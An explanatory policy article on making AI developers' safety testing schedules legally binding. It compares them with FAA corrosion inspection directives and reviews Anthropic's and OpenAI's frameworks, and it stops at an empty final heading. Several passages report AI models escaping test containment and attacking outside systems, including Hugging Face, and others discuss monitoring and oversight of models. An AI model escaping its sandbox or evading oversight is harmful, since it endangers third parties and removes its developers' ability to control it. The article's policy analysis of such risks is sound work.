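# Making industry-drafted AI safety testing schedules legally binding

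## What does it mean to make an industry-written testing schedule binding?

A testing schedule for an AI model sets when the developer must first test the model for dangerous behaviour and how soon it must test again. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write their own schedules, usually inside longer documents on how they handle severe risks. A company that misses a test under a voluntary schedule has broken a promise. Making the schedule binding adds a legal consequence, such as a fine or an order to stop using the model.

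Lawmakers have practical reasons to start from the companies' text. Developers know their models, own the computers that run the tests and have already put something in writing. There is also a political reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest US state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The obvious risk is that companies can write themselves an easy schedule.

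### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators instead set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and 10²⁵ in the European Union. A company whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train therefore has no safety duties under SB 53, but it does have them in the EU if it offers the model there and has no waiver.

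An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a mock company network to attack and count how many of its break-in attempts succeed. The count depends on the testers as well as the model. A model's refusal to hack is little evidence of whether it could, so testers often want a version without the refusals. They also want time, and according to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

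A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. It is narrower than the categories of harm in the statutes. For instance, SB 53 covers AI systems that evade their developers' control, a category that includes many different failures. One is a model finding a gap in its sealed test environment and attacking computers outside. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a news report from October 2026, mentions actual cases in which models got past weak containment and compromised external systems.

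An *evaluation protocol* is a set of written instructions that specifies what developers test a model for, how and when they test it, and which result requires action (the *action level*). The testing schedule is the part that covers when to test, and it has up to three parts of its own. The *initial test* comes before a stated event, such as release. The *repeat interval* is the longest time, or the largest amount of change, allowed between one test and the next. A *trigger* is an event that requires a test regardless of the calendar, such as a new training run or an incident. Repeat tests matter because what a model can do changes after it is first tested, as engineers train it further and connect it to new tools, and users find better ways of getting work out of it.

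*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. It complicates the timing of the initial test, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, and a model that writes code on the company's own servers can do damage during that time.

Companies usually set out their approach to testing in a *frontier AI framework*, a published document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A framework can contain an exact schedule or just a commitment to test "regularly", which barely counts as a schedule because it sets no dates or intervals.

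### An invented schedule for cyber capability

The developer and the numbers here are inventions. Suppose a company called Larkfield adopts this protocol for its newest model:

- **Test:** 50 break-in exercises on sealed copies of ordinary business networks, using a version of the model without safety refusals.
- **Initial test:** before any employee outside the testing team uses the model.
- **Repeat interval:** 90 days, or a 10% increase in training computation, whichever comes sooner.
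- **Triggers:** further training on security material; a new tool that lets the model act outside Larkfield's network; any unauthorised entry into a real system.
- **Action level:** 15 successes out of 50. At that score Larkfield restricts the model to named staff and may not release it until its safeguards hold up in a fresh test.

Larkfield runs the initial test on March 20. The model completes 6 exercises, staff begin using it, and the next test is due on June 18. In early May the engineers want the model to run code on outside servers. That is a trigger, so the team tests again on May 4 with the new tool attached, and the model completes 11 exercises. This test resets the schedule, and the next one is due on August 2. By July the testers are busy with a successor model, and August 2 passes without a test.

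The score rose by 5 in 45 days. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached the action level around June 9 and about 21 by August 2. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the new tool may account for the whole increase. Still, Larkfield missed a test that might well have stopped a release, and even if it had tested on time, it could have spent nearly eight weeks above its own action level without knowing it.

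### Four decisions inside the word "binding"

People who call for binding schedules often run four decisions together. They come apart easily.

Someone has to draft the schedule, which means choosing 90 days rather than 30, and 15 successes rather than 5. The drafter might be Larkfield alone, a group of developers, or a regulator.

A testing schedule written by a trade body gets its legal force from a legislature or regulator. Without that backing, the trade body can hold companies to the schedule only through contracts and membership rules, however well it is written.

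An auditor can easily establish that Larkfield missed its August 2 deadline, but judging whether 50 exercises every 90 days would catch a dangerous model in time is a separate and much harder task. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, splits the two tasks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would also have to retain a licensed private body to assess whether their measures are adequate. Legislators can also make a developer's commitments binding without requiring an outside evaluator. CSIS recounts that California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text, but kept the duty for developers to follow their own frameworks.

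*Who may change the schedule?* This question gets the least attention, but its answer can make the others irrelevant. If Larkfield may lengthen its repeat interval to 180 days on August 1, its next test is due on October 31 and it has not breached the schedule. But if the schedule can't be changed and models learn to complete all 50 exercises, the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and the law would still require companies to run it.

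### Three ways to bind, and two alternatives

The simplest approach, the *own-plan arrangement*, binds each developer to the plan it wrote for itself. SB 53 is an example. This approach lets the people who know the model choose tests that fit it. But it also rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises "periodic" tests avoids the risk of punishment it would take on by promising a test every 90 days.

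Under a *common schedule*, developers draft one document together, perhaps with officials and outside experts, and a regulator makes it mandatory for all of them. No developer gains by promising less than the others, and results can be compared across companies. The drawback is that the same rules apply even where they fit badly. A 90-day interval may suit a model that changes slowly but be far too long for one retrained every week, and a developer with a better testing method still has to run the common one.

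The *baseline programme* uses the same jointly drafted schedule but imposes it only on developers that cannot show that their own programme is effective, meaning good enough to keep the risk within a stated limit. Carrying out a plan exactly as written does not suffice. The developer bears the burden of proof. Europe has a roughly similar arrangement. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's requirement that companies outside an approved code demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission's guidelines suggest that such companies compare their own measures with the code's to identify gaps. European companies choose this route, though, whereas the baseline programme is imposed on developers because they failed to show that their own programme was effective.

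The effect of a baseline programme depends on how readily the judge accepts what developers submit. If the judge accepts everything, the programme becomes the own-plan arrangement with more paperwork, and if the judge accepts nothing, it becomes a common schedule.

Voluntary commitments do not make a testing schedule binding, because nobody gives them legal force. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA. The following month, around 400 scientists argued in an open letter that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. The Paris call for AI safety and security, backed by six governments and ten AI companies, includes a promise to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes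 that it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

At the other end, a regulator can write the rules itself. Australia's government announced on November 10, 2026 that it would legislate mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman's briefing *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that much remains undecided, including which companies the rules would cover. Even under this plan, companies would maintain and publish their own safety frameworks, so regulator-written and industry-written rules may become hard to tell apart once officials work out details like test intervals.

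The table gives the typical answers to the four decisions. Real laws mix them.

| | Who drafts | Who gives it force | Who checks | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Developers, sometimes with governments | Nobody | The developer, or outsiders it invites | The developers |
| Own-plan arrangement | Each developer | Legislature | Public authority, sometimes an auditor | The developer, within legal limits |
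| Common schedule | Developers jointly | Regulator | Regulator or auditors | The drafting group, with the regulator's consent |
| Baseline programme | Developers jointly | Regulator, for firms without an effective programme | Regulator or licensed verifier, which also judges effectiveness | As for a common schedule; a firm's own programme changes with the judge's consent |
| Regulator's own rules | Regulator | Legislature or regulator | Regulator | Regulator |

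### What Larkfield faces for the missed test

If Larkfield's schedule was a voluntary commitment, it faces embarrassment, and only if somebody finds out.

Under an own-plan arrangement, a company that misses a test in its schedule has broken a legal duty. Kodama and Chen give SB 53's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a single missed test, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which may be less than a delayed product launch would cost. Penalties that grow with time can be much larger. The FRONTIER Act summary lists up to $1 million per violation per day, so a test 30 days overdue could cost $30 million if the authorities counted each day. Either kind of penalty gives a company like Larkfield a legal reason to leave specific deadlines such as "90 days" out of its plan.

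A common schedule removes that option. If Larkfield skips the August test, it is in breach whatever its own framework contains, and it cannot argue afterwards that it had something better. It would have needed permission beforehand. Its competitors had to find testers for the same kind of deadline, so the penalty has to outweigh the head start Larkfield gained by skipping the test.

With a baseline programme, the answer depends on Larkfield's position on August 1. If it had already shown that weekly automated tests kept the risk within the limit, it did not have to run a 90-day test and was not in breach on August 2. If the August test was part of the programme it had defended as effective, the omission is evidence against the programme, and the judge can withdraw approval and move Larkfield onto the joint schedule, with a test due at once. If Larkfield was on the joint schedule from the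 start, it is in the same position as under a common schedule. Losing approval is a mild sanction for a company that can accept the joint schedule, so legislators would still have to decide what happens to a company that ignores both its own programme and the joint schedule.

If a regulator wrote the rules itself, missing a test would be a plain regulatory breach. The Australian government has promised "significant penalties" but has not yet named an amount.

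### Why the question is live at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has approved a law that, unlike the other two, requires outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would have brought all three states' rules under federal law, as Saxena explained in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead with a revised version without her Republican partner, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new outline lets more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed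 in September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to unnamed sources cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, and it would set standards for testing models before release. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They have not said what the body could do to a member that skips a test.

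## How did aviation turn an industry-written inspection schedule into law?

Around 1990, airlines and aircraft manufacturers jointly wrote schedules for finding corrosion in ageing aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the schedules compulsory, one aircraft type at a time. An airline could depart from the joint schedule, which the FAA called a baseline program, if it proved that its own schedule worked.

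### Advice that nobody had to follow

On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of cabin skin and structure tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu. The plane was carrying 89 passengers and 6 crew, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989). The decompression swept one flight attendant out of the aircraft, presumably to their death. The pilots managed to land.

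The failure began at a lap joint, where two sheets of skin overlap. The FAA's *Corrosion Prevention and Control Program* (2002), a later proposal for a wider rule, describes the mechanism. The design relied on a bond between the sheets to carry the load. As the bond decayed, the load shifted to the rivets, which could not carry it, and the joint failed from corrosion and metal fatigue.

The NTSB blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and the FAA for failing "to evaluate properly the Aloha Airlines maintenance program" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that Boeing had already proposed inspections of the lap joints in a bulletin, but the FAA had not required them. Many manufacturers also supplied corrosion programmes before 1988, but the FAA saw no reason to make airlines follow them.

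The FAA's *Corrosion Prevention and Control Programs* (1993), an order to its staff, recounts that pilots and mechanics had come to accept classic signs of corrosion as normal, and that repairs were often delayed with no record of why. On July 21, 1989, the NTSB sent the FAA a letter, *Safety Recommendation* (1989), with 17 recommendations. One of them, A-89-59, asked the FAA to develop a model corrosion programme for every airline's approved maintenance programme.

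### From working group to directive

At a conference sponsored by the FAA in June 1988, the airlines' and manufacturers' trade associations had already committed to working out how to keep old aircraft structurally sound. This commitment led to the Airworthiness Assurance Task Force, whose members came from airlines, manufacturers and regulators. In 1989 GAO, the congressional auditor, testified that the work was promising but still needed an overall plan and status reports.

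The task force sponsored a separate working group for each aircraft model because the places that need special attention depend largely on the design. The structures working group for the YS-11, a Japanese airliner, formed in 1990 and brought together Japanese airlines, overhaul shops, the manufacturer Mitsubishi and Japan's aviation authority. The group took until late 1993 to agree on a programme, which is dated November 1, and Japan made it mandatory eight weeks later. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Mitsubishi Model YS–11 and –11A Series Airplanes* (1995) proposed doing the same for the 39 aircraft on the US register.

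An *airworthiness directive* is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. To issue one, the FAA had to find that spreading corrosion was an unsafe condition in that type. The directives for the Boeing 707, 727, 737 and 747 took effect at the end of 1990, two years and eight months after the accident. The FAA eventually issued corrosion directives covering eleven ageing models.

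Only two sections of each manufacturer's document, the baseline programme and the reporting rules, became binding. The FAA could also overrule what the industry had written. The YS-11 document let an operator downgrade the most serious class of corrosion to the mildest if the operator itself decided that an untypical event had caused it. The proposed directive would have required the operator to send its evidence to the FAA for approval. A regulator that adopts AI developers' text wholesale could easily miss a clause like the one in the YS-11 document.

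### What a programme contained

For each area of the aircraft, the baseline programme set a task, a date for first doing it and an interval for repeating it. Mechanics had to take out equipment and furnishings to reach the structure, clean and inspect it, remove all corrosion, make repairs, clear blocked drainage holes, apply a protective compound and put the insulation back dry.

The first date depended on the *implementation age*, the aircraft's age in years since delivery at which the programme should start in that area. The repeat interval was also set in calendar years. If something unforeseen upset its plans, an airline could extend an interval by 10%, to a maximum of six months. A three-year interval could therefore be extended by 3.6 months. The FAA told inspectors to make sure airlines did not simply add 10% to every interval.

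Many aircraft had passed the implementation age before the programme existed. The FAA therefore required airlines to complete the tasks on at least one such Boeing a year, and to finish aircraft more than 20 years old within six years from the end of 1991. An airline with nine Boeings over 20 years old would have had to average one and a half a year. The FAA made exceptions for jobs that mechanics could do only with an engine removed or the landing gear disassembled.

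Mechanics' findings fell into three levels:

| Level | What the mechanics find | What the airline must do after a repeat inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local damage that they can smooth out without removing more metal than the manufacturer allows | Repair it and carry on |
| 2 | Damage that goes beyond those limits, so that a main structural part needs repair or replacement | Repair it, report it to the manufacturer at least quarterly and, unless it is a one-off, adopt an FAA-approved change to the programme within 60 days |
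| 3 | Damage that may make the aircraft unsafe and calls for urgent action | All of the above, and notify the FAA at once; within 7 days, also inspect the same area on every aircraft of that model in its fleet, propose a timetable for doing so, or submit evidence that the case is isolated |

Each year, the manufacturer convened the working group for its model, and airlines and regulators reviewed the corrosion reports together. The group then recommended changes to the baseline, but only the FAA could make them binding, by revising the directive. Of the four decisions described earlier, this left drafting with the industry and control over amendments with the FAA.

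### How an airline proved that its programme was effective

The FAA called a programme effective if repeat inspections consistently found nothing worse than Level 1. Inspectors had to report repeated Level 2 findings even if the airline appeared to be doing everything asked of it.

The first inspection of an aircraft did not count towards this judgement, since it might turn up decades of neglect. Only damage that had appeared since the last treatment could show whether the programme worked. The measure therefore tested the repeat interval as well as the airline. If three years was too long for some area of the aircraft, the next inspection would probably find Level 2 damage there. Such damage is expensive but usually leaves time to shorten the interval before anything breaks.

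Operators had two ways to comply. Those without an approved maintenance programme carried out the baseline task by task, without needing approval. The FAA expected most US airlines to take the second route and add the corrosion tasks to their existing maintenance programmes. An inspector could approve an exact copy of the baseline without further evaluation, and could also accept shorter intervals. An airline that wanted longer intervals had to supply evidence, and one that wanted to keep a different programme had to prove that this programme held corrosion to Level 1. Inspectors could not approve any programme that relied on sampling, so airlines had to inspect every area of every aircraft.

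Every operator therefore started on the baseline schedule and stayed on it unless it proved that an alternative worked. An airline that did so could use its own repeat intervals, but it still had to carry out the initial inspections. If the FAA later tightened the baseline, an airline that consistently held corrosion to Level 1 already complied with the revised directive.

### A worked example

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Model DHC–7 Airplanes* (2006) proposed a programme of 148 inspections per aircraft for a Canadian-built airliner, of which 26 were on the US register. The FAA estimated that each cycle would take 48 hours of work and cost $3,120 per aircraft. All the initial tasks were due within 12 months of the directive taking effect, with repeats every three or six years depending on the task.

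Suppose an airline owned five of these aircraft and the directive took effect on January 1, 2007. (The fleet, dates and findings are invented, but the time limits come from the proposal.) On June 1, 2007, mechanics inspect an area of one aircraft that has a three-year inspection interval and find Level 2 corrosion. The airline has 30 days to repair it and must report it to the manufacturer. Because this was the initial inspection, the programme does not change.

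The next inspection of that area is due by June 1, 2010. If the mechanics find Level 2 again, the damage will have developed in the three years since they cleaned and treated the structure. The airline would then have until July 31 to put in place an FAA-approved way to return to Level 1. It might apply the protective compound more often, or cut the interval to two years and inspect again by June 2012.

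A Level 3 finding on June 1, 2010, would be much more urgent. By June 11 the airline would have to report it and send the FAA either a timetable for inspecting the other four aircraft or evidence that the case was isolated. If the FAA thought the timetable too slow, it could impose another.

Suppose that every repeat inspection found Level 1 at worst and the airline wanted to inspect every four years instead of every three. Under the 1993 order's guideline, the airline should first repeat the task at the existing interval on 75% of its affected aircraft, which here means four of the five. It could not meet that condition until about 2010, or about 2013 for a six-year task. Aviation could wait that long for proof because the aircraft changed little in the meantime.

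### Who watched the airlines

The FAA divided supervision between two offices. An airworthiness inspector, who knew the airline, approved its programme and checked that the airline was carrying out the work. Engineers at a certification office, who knew the aircraft model and had access to the manufacturer's data, advised the inspector and watched for trends across all operators. The inspector was supposed to consult the engineers about any request to lengthen an interval by 10% or more.

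Inspectors had to look at the metal as well as the records. Their checklist included whether mechanics could tell the corrosion levels apart and whether the airline was drying out the insulation and had enough protective compound in stock. Each job card had to be traceable to a numbered task in the directive, so that an inspector could see when and how the airline had done the task. Under the proposed directives, the buyer of a used aircraft had to do the first inspection of each area on the seller's schedule or its own, whichever came sooner, so a sale could not delay an inspection.

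Airlines graded their own corrosion, which was the scheme's obvious weakness. A Level 2 finding could mean extra work across the fleet, and once a mechanic had ground the metal smooth, little evidence of the corrosion's severity remained. The FAA therefore prohibited the repair of potentially serious corrosion until someone had either determined its level or recorded it well enough, with photographs or measurements for example, to determine the level later. This helped, but it still depended on an inspector looking. The NTSB had just criticised the FAA for evaluating an airline's maintenance badly, and the new scheme relied on the same agency to do it better, although its inspectors now had a measurable standard to apply.

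The directives also placed duties on operators but not on the manufacturers whose documents they needed. In *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2005), the FAA complained that manufacturers' voluntary support had sometimes failed. In one case, a manufacturer had committed to finishing assessments of structural repairs by 1993, and operators were still waiting for them. The FAA wanted to legally require manufacturers to deliver such documents, but Boeing and Airbus disputed its authority to do so.

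### The general rule that the FAA dropped

Directives covered one model at a time, and the FAA issued them only after finding an unsafe condition. The agency wanted a single rule requiring a corrosion programme for most aircraft in scheduled service, including newer and smaller ones. Congress had added pressure with the Aging Aircraft Safety Act of 1991. The FAA's *Corrosion Prevention and Control Program_Task 1 Complete File* (1992) shows that the project was on an industry advisory group's list by November 1992. The draft did not reach the White House budget office until March 2001, and the office sent it back six months later. Graham (2001), the official in charge, wrote that his staff had concerns about the analysis and wanted to find the most cost-effective way to deal with ageing aircraft.

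The FAA's proposal, published in October 2002, covered about 7,100 aircraft. Some 2,900 of them would have needed extra work, at a cost to industry of $80 million in present value. The FAA weighed this cost against 25 to 50 corrosion accidents over twenty years, which it valued at $72.5 million to $145 million. The low estimate is less than the cost, even if the rule prevented every accident. The high estimate depends on the implausible assumption that every affected aircraft would keep flying until a corrosion accident ended its service.

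The FAA withdrew the proposal in August 2004. By then, according to its *Corrosion Prevention and Control Program* (2004), about 92% of large airlines' aircraft had a corrosion programme. Directives required one for 45% of the fleet. Another 47% had maintenance programmes that had included corrosion inspections from the start. These were developed through MSG-3, a joint process of airlines and manufacturers related to reliability-centred maintenance. Many of the small commuter aircraft the rule would have covered were already leaving service. Airlines had told the FAA that the rule would duplicate what they already did, and the FAA largely agreed. It kept the option of issuing a directive whenever it found an unsafe condition in the remaining aircraft.

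### Did the programmes reduce corrosion?

There is little evidence on whether the programmes worked. The 2002 proposal includes yearly counts of service difficulty reports involving corrosion for seven groups of aircraft, most of them covered by directives. The total rose from 4,048 in 1990 to 6,323 in 1997, which the FAA took as a sign that the problem was growing. But the biggest jump, from 3,021 to 5,125, came between 1991 and 1992, as the Boeing programmes were starting. Mechanics who strip out a cabin to look for corrosion will find more of it, so the rise may partly reflect more thorough inspection. The counts also don't separate Level 1 corrosion from anything worse, so they can't show whether the programmes were working by the FAA's own measure.

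A contractor that assessed the risks for the FAA found it difficult to link such reports to changes in accident rates, and did not use them to estimate benefits. When the FAA withdrew the rule, it said it believed the existing programmes were effective, but gave no figures on corrosion levels before and after the programmes began. The programmes' wide adoption is well documented, and given how corrosion works, they plausibly improved safety, but nothing the FAA published in these proceedings proves that they did.

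### Why corrosion suited a schedule

Engineers knew what damage to look for. Corrosion thins the metal and helps to start fatigue cracks, and a crack that reaches a corroded section grows about three times as fast. In research on lap joints that the FAA cited, cracks grew over 20,000 to 40,000 flight cycles until they were 6 to 8 millimetres long on each side of a rivet and the metal gave way. Engineers can use the rate of crack growth to calculate an inspection interval. The fictional AI company Larkfield had no such basis for its 90-day interval.

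Corrosion also usually becomes visible before it causes a fatal accident. Even hidden corrosion may leave a blister or bulge in the skin, which mechanics can follow up with instruments. The grading depends on this, because Level 2 is a useful warning only if damage normally passes through it before reaching Level 3. At Aloha, people saw the signs of damage but got used to them. The programmes dealt with that by attaching a duty to each finding.

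Finally, airlines flew many aircraft of the same design, so what inspectors found on one was evidence about the others. Manufacturers collected reports from every operator, including competing airlines, and the working group could see patterns that no single airline would have noticed. The comparison had to allow for where the aircraft flew. The FAA gave the example of an airline with 18 Boeing 727s flying between Pacific islands in salt air and 13 more flying only between dry places. The airline could treat them as two fleets with separate programmes if it tracked any aircraft that moved between them.

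## What do the AI industry's own testing schedules require?

When the FAA made the corrosion programmes law, the industry had already written exact dates and intervals into them. The equivalent documents from AI developers are less specific. Anthropic sets itself deadlines for publishing risk reports, but not for the tests behind them. It once had a numerical testing schedule, which it first loosened and then dropped. OpenAI mostly tests at certain points in a model's development, however far apart those fall.

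### The interval Anthropic missed by three days

Anthropic adopted its first policy in September 2023 and gave itself three months between rounds of evaluations. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that one round finished three days late. The company said its testers had used the extra days to improve their *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. This probably mattered more than the delay, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely.

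In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it would run one after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made since the main training run. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer that triples both raises its effective compute ninefold. If that took a year, the policy's example of a baseline pace, effective compute would increase fourfold in about seven and a half months. At double the pace, it would take under four. Unlike a calendar interval, a compute trigger therefore requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up.

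Anthropic extended its testing deadline from three months to six after a single year, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. It said the shorter deadline had led its teams to test frequently instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss a capability that a slower one would find. But the FAA's corrosion rules would have allowed an overrun of only 10%, about nine days on a three-month deadline, and would have required evidence for a lasting change.

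Under the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance and would instead argue for each model that it was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic thought that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluation could not yet support so precise a number. A law that had locked in the 2023 version would have kept the prescribed tests and the safety margin, including the parts that Anthropic's own testers no longer believed in.

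A trigger that counts training computation would also miss some improvements in models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) points to advances in reasoning that improve models with less additional training than before, so that releases come more often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, still listed concrete timelines for testing among the usual elements of company policies. Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

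### What Anthropic now requires of itself

In the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, with evaluation results for each, and its information may be up to 30 days old at publication. Reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or from the automation of research. Any model that the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

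Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A changed model therefore counts as new when Anthropic judges the change significant, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for that judgement. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff begin using the model.

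Suppose the invented company Larkfield had adopted this policy and published a report on April 1. Its next report would be due by October 1, and skipping the August 2 test would break no commitment. The outside-server tool that its engineers wanted in May would require a new analysis only if Larkfield decided that the risk had risen significantly. If it decided on May 4, the analysis would be due on June 3. If it took until July 1 to decide, the deadline would move to July 31, even though staff might already have been using the tool for two months. A model that had only become better at breaking into networks might not require a new analysis, because the rule for internal models mentions misalignment and automated research but not cyberattacks.

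Anthropic tests more often than this schedule requires. In a post on SB 53, Anthropic says it also releases a system card with each new model, describing the model's capabilities and safety evaluations.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Outside reviewers must examine a report if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check that it has followed its own procedures, a review that will focus on "procedural compliance, not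 substantive outcomes". The FAA's inspectors also had to check whether corrosion was actually staying at Level 1.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April 2 and July 8, 2026. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Most of the revisions were small, and one gave the trust more power over outside review. Two changed the timing rules. In May, Anthropic refined the conditions for extra analyses. In July, it introduced the 30-day allowance for out-of-date information because its staff had struggled to work very recent developments into a thorough report at short notice. If a law bound Anthropic to this text as amended from time to time, the company could keep making such changes itself.

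### OpenAI's checkpoints

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits the company to evaluating models during development and before deployment. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Because releases had become so frequent, OpenAI wanted *scalable* evaluations, which it can run quickly on each new model. It also wanted "periodic deeper dives" to check that the quick tests are still accurate.

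Test results trigger safeguard requirements at two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release and, for cyber capability, also before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development if it has not yet specified what would suffice. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

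In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This happened during testing, so a rule requiring only a test before release would not have prevented it. In the following weeks, OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

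OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out how the company responded. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, held back its largest planned training run, and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

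A 90-day interval looks slow next to monitoring on this scale, but Larkfield's break-in exercises measure whether a model could attack an outside computer if someone asked. A monitor can catch such an attack but can't show that a model is capable of one it hasn't attempted.

OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November 18 the company was describing new checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Employees therefore can't start using a model for practical work until it has passed a review, whereas a rule that covered only release would let them use it without one. Once the model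 is in use, the next checkpoint comes only when OpenAI wants to give it wider access. The advisory group's role is also loosely worded, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

### The document that the law reaches

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document to comply with the law and another for their own purposes. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework does cover cyberattacks. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the measures it considers most important, including some that go beyond the law.

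OpenAI has made the same division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. The company has kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach. The legal document includes a good argument for repeat testing. OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users and engineers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Its commitments are weaker than that argument. Models undergo evaluations before deployment, but risk assessment more generally "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI applies the framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

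A law that binds developers to their official frameworks would not automatically make their other commitments enforceable. These include Anthropic's three-to-six-month reporting cycle, which is a promise under its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews, which it announced in a blog post. The companies may have sound reasons for keeping separate documents, but this lets them put a demanding commitment in one and the wording that carries legal risk in another.

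| | First assessment | What calls for another | Internal use | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026, voluntary) | Analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Three to six months since the last report, or a significant rise in capability or risk | Covered if Anthropic finds significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research; analysis within 30 days | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
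| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025, voluntary) | During development and before deployment | Further deployments; "periodic" deeper checks | Safeguards for large-scale use at High cyber capability, and during development at Critical | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| OpenAI, stage reviews (November 2026, voluntary) | Before a model leaves the research stage | Move to wider deployment | A stage of its own, with a review beforehand | The company; the advisory group may review and a board committee may oversee |
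| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026, legal) | Before deployment | Assessment "may" continue through the model's life | Covered in some cases | The company, informed by the advisory group |

### How twelve frameworks scored

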